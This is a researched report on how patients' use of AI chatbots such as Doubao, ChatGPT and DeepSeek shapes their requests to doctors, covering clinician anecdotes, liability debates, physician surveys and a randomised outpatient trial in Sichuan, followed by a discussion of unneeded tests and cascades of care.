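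Her precise description gave Sundar information that could change *b*, the expected benefit of the test, because faintness and spinning have different causes. Naming the test added pressure by raising *r*, the burden of refusing, because Sundar now had to order it or explain why not. A doctor irritated by the request could easily overlook the useful description.

Phoenix News's Chinese article *医生，豆包说你诊断错了* ("Doctor, Doubao says your diagnosis is wrong", 2026) includes a clearer case of unneeded care. Yu Mi, an emergency doctor in Jiangsu province, saw a student who had come into contact with a small amount of a chemical during an experiment. The student read out a list of tests from Doubao, ByteDance's popular chatbot. One was a blood gas test, which requires blood from an artery. Yu normally orders it for people who are in shock, unconscious or struggling to breathe, and this student had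 walked in fully alert. But he insisted, so she ordered it. By her account, all four links in the chain described in the first section were present.

Families sometimes ask surgeons to meet a numerical target. Relatives of a stomach cancer patient researched the operation with AI, then told Zhu Mansheng, a surgeon in Guangzhou, that they wanted him to remove at least 30 lymph nodes. Lü, Lin and Chen (2026) explain in *患者自带AI诊断进诊室，医生为何先叹气？* ("Why do doctors sigh when patients bring an AI diagnosis?") that research does link more thorough removal to survival. But the relatives had not learned that the right number depends on the stage of the cancer and on how many nodes the surgeon can find, which may be fewer than 30 in an early case.

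### Questions and scripts for the visit

Chatbots also help patients plan what to say. Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a woman who asked Microsoft's Copilot about the results of a heart test. Copilot offered to draft "pointed" questions so that her doctors wouldn't "gloss over anything". Anthropic told Scientific American that its chatbot, Claude, should be used to help people prepare for conversations with their doctors, not to replace them.

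Cheryl Reed, a writer in Virginia, had been prescribed amiodarone, a drug that prevents dangerous heart rhythms. She believed it was causing new abnormalities in her blood tests and asked ChatGPT how to convince her doctor to take her off it. ChatGPT produced a five-part plan and a script, and told her that stressing lab evidence and safety "gives your doctor very little ground to argue". Her doctor was reluctant but eventually told her she could stop.

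The blood tests were a clinical reason to reconsider the drug, while the script was openly meant to make it harder for the doctor to refuse. Her story doesn't show which of them changed the doctor's mind, or whether stopping the drug was the right decision. If it was wrong, pressure did harm by removing care she needed.

The chatbot can also draft a question that could lead to less care, such as whether the coughing woman really needs an antibiotic.

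### Citing AI as a second opinion

Benjamin Tolchin, a neurologist and bioethicist at Yale, told the New York Times about an older woman who came into hospital struggling to breathe. Her doctors thought fluid was building up in her lungs and recommended a drug to clear it. A relative wanted to give her more fluid instead, as ChatGPT had advised. The hospital refused because this could have killed her. The family took her to another hospital, which also refused. Pressure is more likely to change a decision when the choice between treatments is close, which it was not here.

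Tolchin suspected that the relative had not told ChatGPT about the woman's heart failure or the signs of fluid in her lungs. If so, the doctors were arguing against an opinion based on an incomplete description of her condition.

Some second opinions from chatbots are useful. Phoenix News interviewed a man whose mother had advanced liver cancer and was repeatedly hospitalized because her sodium and potassium levels were unstable. Doctors told him it was hard to say why. The chatbot DeepSeek gave him a list of possible causes. He raised these one by one with specialists in several departments and came to suspect two strong diuretics. A kidney specialist replaced both drugs, and over the next two months her levels were unstable less often.

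He had made over a hundred outpatient visits to the hospital during her illness and thought that about 80% of his consultations had little value. Some of these may still have been needed. A visit that rules out a thyroid problem, for example, may look wasted afterwards but have been worth making at the time.

In September 2026, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", according to *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026). The American Medical Association (AMA) and five other physician organisations replied the next day that such claims risk undermining patients' trust. Chatbots did diagnose better than the doctors in Luohe, but they also suggested unneeded care, and a patient who has heard Kennedy's claim may be less willing to let a GP rule that care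 out.

### Checking the doctor's answer

Early on 18 July, Yu treated a man who had been drinking and had cut his head in a fight. She ordered a CT scan, saw no bleeding inside the skull, and sent him for a tetanus injection. He soon returned with the chatbot Doubao speaking from his phone. It said that the written report indicated a bleed and that the doctor might have made a mistake.

The report mentioned a "high-density shadow", which can mean a bleed or a harmless calcium deposit. Yu explained this twice, but the man was still drunk and became agitated, and new patients were queueing. She called a neurosurgeon, who went through the scan in front of the man and agreed with her. The visit took half an hour, three times as long as usual.

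Yu could have seen two more patients in the extra 20 minutes. She gave the man no unneeded test, but he did get a neurosurgeon's opinion that she thought he didn't need. A less confident doctor might have repeated the scan.

Checking a doctor's advice with a chatbot can also turn patients against treatment. An ear specialist in Wuhan prescribed levofloxacin drops to loosen a child's earwax and explained that children should not swallow the drug but can safely use it in the ear. The parent later returned, waited half an hour, and told the doctor that, according to the chatbot Doubao, children can't use levofloxacin. The parent then filed a complaint, though the wait may have contributed as much as the chatbot's answer.

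### Patients who don't mention AI

Many patients never tell the clinician that they asked a chatbot. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 29% of physicians said no patient had disclosed using AI. Only 8% said most of their patients disclosed it, although 30% believed most were probably using it.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* reports that some patients used what they had learned from chatbots without saying where it came from, because they feared rejection or belittlement. One man said that when he showed his doctor the information, the doctor threw the paper down in front of him and told him to let ChatGPT examine him. Another patient's doctor responded well and said he sometimes used AI himself. The man whose mother had liver cancer estimated that 90% of doctors reacted badly when he mentioned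 AI, and he advised other families not to cite it.

Doctors can't tell that a request comes from AI advice if the patient doesn't say so. If the man with the sore back asks for an MRI without mentioning the chatbot, his GP can't find out what he told it or correct its advice. Jordan Dale, a physician at Houston Methodist Hospital, wants patients who use ChatGPT Health to show him the conversation, partly because AI answers go wrong when patients leave out context (Benton (2026), in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*).

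### The fear of a lawsuit

A medical student told Phoenix News about a patient with a broken leg who agreed to surgery but refused a spinal anaesthetic because Doubao had recommended a nerve block instead. During the discussion, the doctor noticed a relative filming. The student said a camera makes doctors feel the family may be preparing to sue.

Copic, an American malpractice insurer, warns in *When Patients Bring AI into the Exam Room* that visits like these make doctors more likely to be accused of failing to order a test, even when their care follows the guidelines. Copic gives no claims figures and relies mainly on Sundar's essay, so the warning rests on professional judgement. It advises doctors to write down that they discussed the AI's suggestion and why they declined it, and to avoid phrases such as "patient demands". Following this advice may protect the doctor, but it also makes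 a refusal take longer.

In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026), Berz argues from English case law that a doctor is not liable merely for declining to follow an AI prediction. Doctors would have a duty to use an AI tool only if regulators had approved it, their institution had endorsed it and how it works was transparent. A patient's own chatbot is unlikely to meet all three conditions. China has no specific rules on liability for AI in medicine, and a lawyer told Lü and colleagues that courts there still apply the ordinary principle of fault.

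At the summit where Kennedy spoke, OpenAI executive Felipe Millon said that not getting a second opinion from AI is already malpractice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, disagrees because using AI is not yet customary. But it adds that a doctor who rejects a correct AI recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. Doctors also seem to have a duty to respond to what a patient reports. O'Connor told MedCity News (2026) that AI information becomes part of the clinical picture once a patient raises it, just as a friend's advice would, and that saying nothing is rarely safer.

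Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, thinks following AI is the greater danger. He argues, as Littrell reports, that a doctor who departs from the standard of care on AI's advice and harms the patient has by definition violated that standard. This is a good reason to refuse a risky drug but a weaker one to refuse a scan, because an unneeded scan seldom causes an injury that anyone would sue over.

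The best evidence that juries might punish clinicians for disagreeing with AI is about AI tools that clinicians use themselves. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan, in one case a brain bleed.

| What participants learned about AI | Share siding with the patient |
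|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Telling participants about the AI's error rates made them more lenient. In a follow-up with 282 people, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, about 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after receiving the AI's warning. This fell to 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after the warning. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, said that the fear of disagreeing with AI leads to extra scans and tests for patients.

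These results may not apply to a patient's chatbot. The radiologists' AI had analyzed the scan, while a chatbot may have only what the patient typed, so jurors might find it easier to excuse a doctor who ignored the chatbot. But they might also be angrier at a doctor who refused a patient's direct request.

Even if the effect were equally large, it would rarely matter. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 patients like the man with the sore back has a tumour that an MRI would find, and that each of these patients sues if the GP refuses the scan. If the chatbot's suggestion raised her chance of losing by 18 percentage points, she would lose one extra case for about every 55,000 refusals. She may still fear a lawsuit far more than this number warrants, because even a case she wins could mean months of worry.

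Doctors interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) expressed similar fears about their own AI tools. They worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation that stays in the patient's record. This fear can raise *r* whether or not the law justifies it.

### What clinicians say

The AMA surveyed 1,692 American physicians in January and February 2026, and about 1,180 of them answered its questions on patients' use of AI. Seventy percent saw patients' use of general chatbots for health information as positive or as having no impact. Their views depended heavily on what patients used AI for.

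| What patients might use AI for | Would never or rarely want it | Would sometimes or definitely want it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about medicines and side effects | 17% | 68% |
| General health questions | 15% | 64% |
| Interpreting new symptoms before a visit | 35% | 40% |
| Second opinions on a diagnosis or treatment | 40% | 37% |
| Interpreting radiology reports and images | 46% | 31% |

Physicians were much more divided over the uses most likely to lead to a request or a disagreement, so the 70% figure gives little indication of how they feel about a patient who arrives with a diagnosis and wants a scan.

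Lü and colleagues report a survey by Fudan University's ageing institute in which about 70% of doctors had seen outpatients who used AI to look up health information. About 73% worried that AI would increase patients' anxiety or misunderstanding. When an AI answer differs from their own, 48% said they discuss it with the patient, 20% said they explain the difference in detail, and under 3% said they simply reject it. Lü and colleagues give no sample size, but the exact percentages all match whole numbers of people in a group of 75. If there were only 75 doctors, the 48% could be off by about 11 points either way. Doctors may also describe themselves as more patient than they are, since families who spoke to Phoenix News and to the cancer researchers remembered some much harsher reactions.

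Some clinicians see advantages in patients arriving prepared. For *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, Super, Bawa and Asan (2026) interviewed seven American and eight Dutch primary care doctors. Some thought that AI could help patients understand their symptoms and convey their urgency. A Dutch GP said he was no more afraid of AI than of Google, because he could tell patients which information was right. Others worried that patients would misread AI's answers and become anxious. Zhu, the surgeon whose patient's family wanted 30 lymph nodes removed, still thought it good for patients to read about their illness, because it saves him some basic explanation.

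Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee GPs in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. Four said that patients' use of AI creates extra uncertainty that doctors have to deal with. Four also raised the risk of too many tests, but the one quoted said that AI suggests more diagnostics than necessary, which could also apply to doctors' own use of it. All the doctors in both interview studies used AI themselves, so they may be less worried about it than their colleagues.

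The most direct survey evidence on requests comes from ZS, a consultancy, which found that 68% of more than 1,400 physicians in the United States, Germany and China had seen an increase in patients asking for a specific therapy by name (Shryock (2026), in *Patients trust AI almost as much as their doctors*). The figure doesn't isolate the effect of AI, and patients also learn drug names from commercials, social media and friends. It also counts physicians who noticed an increase, so it could be high even if each saw only a few more requests.

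### Whether care has changed

Clinicians can report that they ordered a test a patient asked for, but they can't observe what would have happened without the chatbot. The student in Jiangsu might have found the same list of tests through a search engine. Clinicians also don't know when patients hide their AI use, and they probably remember the man who brought his phone back to the door better than the people who quietly accepted their advice. Reporters also tend to favor dramatic cases. Lü and colleagues put Doubao's health consultations at more than 20 million a day, so stories like Yu's would keep appearing even if such visits were extremely rare.

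Medical records or insurance claims could show which tests and drugs patients received, but not which patients consulted AI without telling anyone. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients use a chatbot and only ten of them say so. Anyone comparing those ten with the other 90 would count 20 users as non-users and underestimate any effect by more than a fifth. The comparison could also overstate the effect, because patients who mention AI may be the ones who ask for the most or are the most ill.

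*Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT*, an October 2026 survey in western Saudi Arabia, lists the effect on healthcare use as a question that still needs research. A randomised trial can include patients who don't tell their doctor they used a chatbot, because it compares everyone who was offered one with everyone who was not.

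## What happened when patients were randomly offered a chatbot before a visit?

In June 2025 a public hospital in Sichuan, in south-west China, began sending a link to a medical chatbot to some of its outpatients, whom a computer picked at random. Chen and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported in July 2026 that patients who got the link received fewer prescriptions and more tests. The trial is the best evidence so far on whether AI advice changes the care people receive, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they needed that care.

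### How the trial worked

The hospital sees about 900 outpatients a day. Many are farmers, and they book directly with specialists because there are no GPs to refer them. A visit lasts about nine minutes.

Chen and colleagues first randomly divided the hospital's 179 outpatient doctors into an exposed group of 117 and an unexposed group of 62. Then, each time an adult booked online with an exposed doctor, the patient had an even chance of receiving the link. Patients of unexposed doctors never received it. The trial excluded children and the patients, about a third of the total, who walked in without booking online.

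| Group | Doctor | Link to the chatbot | Completed visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Exposed | Yes | 5,828 |
| Control | Exposed | No | 5,838 |
| Unexposed | Unexposed | No | 6,010 |

The same doctors saw the first two groups, so comparing those groups shows the effect of the link. Comparing the last two groups shows whether seeing some chatbot users changed how doctors treated their other patients.

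The link arrived about a day before the visit, with a message from the hospital encouraging the patient to use it. Patients did so before only 998 of 5,828 visits (17.1%). Younger people, men, people with formal jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to try it. The link did not affect how many patients turned up for their appointments.

### What the chatbot told patients

About two thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong. Patients seldom mentioned tests or drugs, but the chatbot often did. Chen and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each reply recommended a test or treatment and whether it included a warning.

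| Topic | Patients' messages that mentioned it | Replies that mentioned it | Of those replies, recommended it with no warning | Of those replies, gave a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 8.5% | 58.2% | 94.5% | 3.3% |
| Antibiotics | 0.1% | 18.2% | 7.8% | 87.6% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 0.8% | 11.0% | 3.8% | 90.8% |
| Other medicines | 11.4% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 69.7% |

The 94.5% figure may overstate how strongly the chatbot recommended tests. One reply told a patient to go to hospital for a blood count if a fever lasted beyond the third day or got worse. GPT-4o counted this as recommending a test without a warning, although the advice was conditional and quite sensible. It also counted replies that only listed tests and what they were for. The figure shows that the chatbot rarely mentioned any drawback of testing, but it doesn't show that the tests were unnecessary.

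Other chatbots give similar advice. Chen and colleagues sent 957 of the patients' opening messages to six other models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5-plus and DeepSeek-V3. These models recommended tests without a warning in 92% to 99% of the replies that mentioned them. For medicines, the range was 10% to 56%. Some of that spread comes from phrasing. GPT-4o often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" a medicine, which counted as a recommendation even though it left the decision to the doctor.

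### Fewer prescriptions and more tests

The next table shows the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of receiving the link whether or not the patient used it. The last column shows the estimated effect on patients who used the chatbot.

| Outcome of the visit | Share of all visits | Effect of the link (points) | Estimated effect on users (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −26.7 |
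| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −12.9 |
| Antibiotic | 13% | −1.5 | −8.9 |
| Opioid | 3% | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| At least one test | 23% | +2.7 | +16.1 |
| Return within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −7.0 |

For every 1,000 patients who received the link, 46 fewer left with a prescription and 27 more had a test. Each change is very unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could explain the opioid result and might explain the fall in return visits.

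The antibiotic result is less certain than the fall in prescriptions overall. Some patients came more than once in the month and got the link for one visit but not another, so Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only each patient's first visit. Prescriptions still fell, by 3.7 points, and the rise in testing grew to 3.6 points. The fall in antibiotics shrank to 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. When the researchers allowed for possible similarities among visits to the same doctor, the changes in prescribing and testing held up, but the fall in return visits was no longer even marginally significant.

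Average spending per visit fell by only about half a yuan, from 206 yuan (roughly $29). Patients spent a little less on medicines and apparently a little more on tests. The trial therefore found no sign that AI advice saves or costs money. But spending varies so much between visits that the trial could have missed a change of about 7% in either direction from offering the link, or around 40% among patients who used the chatbot.

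### From the offer to the use

The effect on users comes from a simple division. Of every 1,000 patients who received the link, 171 used the chatbot and 829 ignored it. If the link did nothing to the 829, then all 46 of the missing prescriptions must belong to the 171:

effect on users = 4.6 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 27 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that the link changed care only through use of the chatbot, but the hospital's message might also have prompted some people to think about their symptoms before the visit, or to ask a chatbot they already had on their phone. If prescriptions fell by just one point among the 829, the effect on users would be 22 points instead of 27.

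It also assumes that the link did not affect the control patients. They couldn't open it, since each link was tied to one appointment, but their doctors might have changed their habits after seeing patients who had used the chatbot. The comparison with the unexposed doctors suggests that those habits did not change.

Even if both assumptions hold, the answer applies only to people who would use a chatbot if a hospital sent them one. They may differ from the woman with the cough, who went to a chatbot on her own.

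An effect of 27 points would be remarkable, because it would mean that about a quarter of users left without a prescription they would otherwise have received, in most cases after sending the chatbot one message and reading one reply. The estimated 13-point fall in prescriptions for traditional Chinese medicine among users is even harder to believe. The chatbot mentioned these remedies in 11% of its replies, and so in at most 14% of conversations. To produce the estimated fall, its warnings would have had to prevent a prescription in nearly every one of those conversations, even though many patients would not have been prescribed the remedies anyway.

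Perhaps the chatbot's general warnings about medicines made patients wary of all of them. The estimate may also be too high, as its margin of error runs from about 5 to 21 points. The 16-point rise in testing is easier to believe, because the chatbot mentioned tests in more than half of its replies.

### Which doctors changed their decisions

After the trial, Chen and colleagues asked the doctors whether medical knowledge that patients pick up elsewhere is helpful, and whether patients should closely follow their doctor's recommendations. The link had much larger effects on visits to doctors who welcomed outside knowledge.

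| Doctor's view | Effect on prescriptions (points) | Effect on testing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' outside knowledge is "very helpful" | −10.4 | +9.4 |
| Any other answer | −3.5 | +0.7 |
| Strongly agrees that patients should closely follow recommendations | −3.2 | +1.5 |
| Any other answer | −6.8 | +4.6 |

The averages imply that the doctors in the first row handled only about a fifth of the visits but account for most of the extra testing. This suggests that a patient's chatbot has the most effect when the doctor is willing to listen. But the doctors answered these questions after a month of seeing patients who had used the chatbot. Some may have called outside knowledge very helpful because those visits had gone well, in which case their openness was partly a result of the trial.

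Antibiotic prescribing fell by 2.2 points among doctors who had prescribed more antibiotics than most of their department before the trial, and by only 0.3 points among the rest, who had fewer prescriptions to cut. The pattern for traditional Chinese medicine was similar.

The exposed doctors did not treat their other patients differently. Their control patients received about the same care as patients of the unexposed doctors, and the gap between the two groups of doctors closed immediately when the trial ended. But chatbot users made up only about one in twelve of the exposed doctors' online bookings, and a smaller share of all their patients, including walk-ins. Doctors might well change their habits if a third of their patients arrived with AI advice.

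The chatbot may have had a lasting effect on patients. Chen and colleagues followed them from October to December 2025, months after the links had expired. Prescribing had returned to normal, but visits by patients who had received the link were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The gap works out to roughly nine points among patients who used the chatbot, which would be a large effect for a short conversation in June. Some patients may have later consulted other chatbots, or their doctors may have been following up on earlier test results.

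### What patients and doctors thought of the visits

In a survey after their visits, 83.3% of patients who received the link said they were very satisfied, compared with about 86% in the other two groups. 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% in the other groups. After adjustment for differences among patients and among doctors, the gap in intended compliance was 4.1 percentage points. The gap in satisfaction could be due to chance.

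Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those who received the link were less likely to answer than the others. The hospital's records also show that patients who received the link bought the medicines and completed the tests their doctors ordered about as often as everyone else. They may have felt more doubtful without acting on it. Or they may have raised their doubts during the visit, so the doctor didn't write prescriptions they would have ignored.

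Their doctors had a better impression. Of the 109 exposed doctors who responded, 27 (25%) said patients described their symptoms very clearly, compared with 12 of the 62 unexposed doctors (19%), but these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Fewer of the exposed doctors described their patients as very compliant, which agrees with what the patients said.

Among the chatbot users who answered the survey, 81% said they had told the doctor about using it. That is a much higher rate than American physicians report, probably because the hospital had sent the link. Doctors may be more receptive to patients who cite the hospital's own tool than to those who cite Doubao, so the trial may overstate how readily doctors go along with an ordinary chatbot's advice.

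Patients in every group may have been using other chatbots. Doctors whose patients had not received the link guessed that 16% of those patients had consulted AI. If control patients did use AI, the trial measured the effect of adding one more chatbot, and the total effect of AI could be larger.

### Why the orders changed

Chen and colleagues attribute the results to AI companies' fear of being sued. A company might be liable if its chatbot recommends a drug that harms someone, whereas patients and insurers pay for an unneeded test. One aim of OpenAI's published guidelines for its models is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. Chen and colleagues add that if models' caution about medicines simply reflected the medical evidence, it would not vary so widely from model to model.

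This account of the companies' motives is plausible, but the trial did not test it. The trial compared one chatbot with no chatbot, so it could not show that the warnings caused the fall in prescriptions. To show that, the researchers would have had to give some patients a less cautious version, and even then the results would not explain why a company had made its chatbot cautious.

The argument from differences between models is also weak. Models can differ because of their training data or their phrasing, and the argument doesn't apply to the advice about tests, on which all of them agreed. That advice also has an ordinary medical reason. A chatbot can't listen to a patient's chest, so it makes sense for it to suggest finding out what is wrong before suggesting a drug.

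The trial's public registration, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025), also does not show that the researchers expected this pattern. It lists prescriptions, tests and visit length among the main outcomes but contains no prediction of whether any of them would rise or fall. The results published in July do not include the effect on visit length, which would have helped show whether patients with AI advice take up more of a doctor's time.

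The fall in antibiotic prescribing looks more like the result of Currie's 2011 experiment, in which doctors prescribed less when a patient asked a knowledgeable question. Patients probably did not drop requests they had planned to make, since hardly any of them mentioned antibiotics to the chatbot. Some doctors may also have ordered a test and waited for the result before choosing a drug. Even if every extra test had replaced a prescription, that would explain only 2.7 points of the 4.6-point fall.

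Of the trial's results, the extra tests bear most directly on patient demand pressure, and they have several possible explanations. Suppose the man with the sore back had been a patient at this hospital. He might have asked for a scan because the chatbot mentioned one, which would raise *r*, the doctor's burden of refusing. He might have described his pain more precisely, which could change *b*, the expected benefit of the scan. Or he might have said nothing about scans but seemed so well informed that the doctor ordered one to guard against a complaint.

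Chen and colleagues favour the first explanation over the third, because the extra testing was concentrated among doctors who welcome patients' knowledge. Doctors who feared complaints would have less reason to welcome it. But doctors who value what patients know might also make better use of a clear account of the symptoms, so the result doesn't show whether they ordered more tests because patients asked for them or because patients gave them useful information. The researchers would have needed recordings of the visits to tell.

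Money could also have played a part. The doctors' pay did not depend on drug sales and the hospital could not mark up medicines, which helps explain why the doctors gave up prescriptions without much resistance. But the hospital charged for each test, so a patient who asked for one may have been an easy sale, as seems to have happened with antibiotics in Currie's later experiment.

Chen and colleagues did not assess whether patients needed the tests they got or the drugs they went without. They note that Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe antibiotics and traditional medicine, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary. The fall in return visits, if it is real, might mean that patients recovered sooner, or only that they saw less reason to come back. Of the four links in the chain from the first section, the trial shows that a chatbot suggested tests and that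 more patients then had them, but not whether patients asked for the tests or whether the tests were unneeded.

### One hospital in Sichuan

Doctors at this hospital prescribed something in 87% of visits and ordered tests in only 23%, which left a lot of room for prescriptions to fall and tests to rise. In a clinic that prescribes less, the same advice would probably prevent fewer prescriptions. The advice might still add tests there, because the extra testing depended on whether the doctor welcomed patients' knowledge.

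The mix of patients was also unusual, since about a quarter of the doctors were psychiatrists, whose patients seldom need antibiotics or scans. Every patient saw a specialist, often one they had never met, for nine minutes. A GP who has known the woman with the cough for years has more ways to reassure her without ordering anything, and can ask her to come back if it gets worse.

### Other randomised trials

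In a second Chinese trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. PreA questioned each patient for three or four minutes, then wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist spent about 15 seconds reading it just before the visit.

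Visits with PreA lasted 3.1 minutes on average, compared with 4.4 without it. Patients with PreA rated their satisfaction at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for those without it, whereas satisfaction in Sichuan did not rise and may have fallen. One reason may be that the specialist already knew what the chatbot had concluded, so the patient did not have to bring it up and perhaps be contradicted. But the patients knew which group they were in, and those without PreA may have given lower scores because they had missed out.

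Tao and colleagues detected no change in the number of tests or treatments that doctors recorded. They checked only about 300 sets of notes from each group, too few to detect a rise of 2.7 points. However, everyone in the PreA groups used the chatbot, so it is fairer to compare the result with the 16-point rise among users in Sichuan, and they probably would have detected a change that large. It could still have been missed, because in about a quarter of the notes from PreA visits the doctor left blanks where the researchers wanted to compare test orders. If the result is right, a chatbot that suggests tests to the doctor may lead to fewer extra tests than one that suggests them to the patient, who then has to ask for them.

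The other randomised studies did not measure what doctors ordered. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios, with no doctor involved. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), all 2,113 participants used a chatbot, and the researchers tested whether short training videos helped them understand their own health needs.

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) likewise gave everyone a chatbot. American patients used either a basic version of Google's Gemini or one of the versions that took them through a series of steps, including a list of questions for the doctor. Of those who used the step-by-step versions, 74% felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57% of those who used the basic one.

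That study gives some evidence on the step that the Sichuan trial did not observe. Two weeks later, 59 participants reported that they had seen a clinician, and about 42 of them had raised the topics they prepared with the chatbot. The true share may be lower, because people who answer a follow-up survey are probably also more likely to follow a plan. The topics were also not necessarily requests, since a patient could as easily have asked about side effects as demanded a scan.

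In January, Chitla, Cui and Li (2026) registered *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, a trial in Chinese clinics that may provide more evidence on doctors' decisions. As with PreA, the AI questions the patient and gives the doctor its notes. The researchers plan to check whether those notes distort doctors' decisions.

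## When is the extra care unneeded, and what harm does it do?

Extra care after a request is overuse only if the patient didn't need it, and some patients ask for care that a doctor has wrongly withheld. The women with major depression in Kravitz's trial often got treatment only when they asked for medicine. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found diagnostic errors in 15% of adult inpatients. Of the patients with errors, 83% were harmed, and failure to order a needed test was a common cause of the errors. *Evidence for underuse of effective medical services around the world* (Glasziou, Straus and colleagues, 2017) describes underuse as common worldwide. The extra tests in the Sichuan trial could therefore have corrected underuse, added to overuse, or both.

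### How researchers judge need

Researchers judge need by checking care against guidelines, by asking experts to review it, or by looking at what happened to patients afterwards.

Many guideline criteria come from Choosing Wisely, a campaign that publishes lists of care doctors should usually avoid. MedPAC, which advises the US Congress on Medicare, describes 26 measures that Schwartz and colleagues drew from such lists and applied to insurance claims. Each measure has a broad version, which catches more unneeded care but also flags some care that patients needed, and a narrow version, which wrongly flags less care but misses more that was unneeded. By the broad versions, 42% of people on Medicare received unneeded care in a year, compared with 25% by the narrow versions.

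According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Unnecessary care in Medicare population found to be prevalent*, the broad version counted any back scan for someone diagnosed with low back pain. The narrow version counted only scans within six weeks, and only if the claim listed no diagnosis that would justify one. The man with the sore back moved his sofa two weeks ago, so both versions would count his MRI as unneeded, even if he had lost feeling in his legs and his doctor had left this off the claim.

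Most guidelines depend on details that claims data don't record. *Developing indicators for measuring low-value care* assessed 824 Choosing Wisely recommendations and found only 17 that researchers could measure in hospital claims, though some of the others may be unmeasurable there because they concern care outside hospital.

Experts can read the doctor's notes and take such details into account, but they don't always agree. In *Selecting indicators for the measurement of low-value care using German claims data*, panellists rated possible measures from 1 to 9, and the researchers recorded agreement when 80% of the ratings fell in the same third of the scale as the median, so a fifth could fall elsewhere. Results also depend on how terms are defined. The study of inpatients found about twice the error rate of a recent American study that used similar methods (15% against 7%), possibly because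 it defined error more broadly.

One patient's outcome is a poor guide to whether a test was needed, because a needed scan can come back normal and an unneeded one can happen to find a tumour. Comparing the outcomes of groups is more useful. When people who routinely get a test do no better than similar people who don't, most of those tested probably didn't need it.

### Testing people who are probably well

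Suppose 1,000 people are tested for a disease that 1% of them have. The test is positive in 90% of people with the disease (90% sensitivity) and negative in 90% of people without it (90% specificity).

| Test result | Have the disease | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Negative | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 people with a positive result (8%) have the disease. The other 99 are false positives. If *p* is the share of people tested who have the disease, the chance that a positive result is correct is

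0.9*p* ÷ (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is 10% instead of 1%, this chance rises from 8% to 50% with the same test. Coughing up blood would raise *p* for the woman with the cough, but asking firmly for an X-ray would not.

The chance of a false positive also rises with the number of tests. In the comparison of chatbots with doctors in Luohe, DeepSeek R1 suggested about five tests per consultation. If a healthy person had five tests like the one above, and the tests' errors were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

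Scans of healthy people show a similar pattern. *A Just Standard*, an article on the ethics of brain imaging research, describes a comparison of two ways to check 1,000 volunteers' scans for the UK Biobank, a large medical research project. In one, a radiologist reviewed every scan, and in the other, a radiologist reviewed only those flagged as suspicious by the radiographers who took them.

| | Radiologist reviewed every scan | Radiographers flagged scans first |
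|---|---|---|
| People with a potentially serious finding | 179 | 18 |
| Serious diagnosis after follow-up | 21 | 5 |
| False alarm | 158 | 13 |

Reviewing every scan found 16 additional serious conditions and caused 145 additional false alarms, or about nine for each extra diagnosis. Many volunteers said the findings had affected their emotional well-being, finances or work, and most of these volunteers had nothing serious. Whether the reviews were worthwhile depends on how much early diagnosis helped the 16 people with serious conditions, which the figures don't show.

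### Cascades of care

An unexpected test result can set off a cascade of further tests, visits and procedures. In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) surveyed 376 American internists (doctors who treat adults) about incidental findings, which are results that call for action but are unrelated to the reason for the test. Almost all the doctors had seen a cascade, and about 91% had seen one uncover something important and treatable. Fruitless cascades were more frequent, with 31% of doctors seeing one at least monthly, compared with 15% who saw a useful one that often. Most (87%) said cascades had harmed their patients, usually through worry, the burden of treatment or cost, although 16% reported physical harm.

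Only a third of the doctors thought the test that led to their latest cascade might have been inappropriate, so appropriate tests cause cascades too. Among the doctors who followed up their latest finding, 31% did so partly because they feared a lawsuit and 20% partly because the patient asked. The burden of refusing, *r*, may well be higher at this stage than before the first test, because the patient can now point to an abnormal result.

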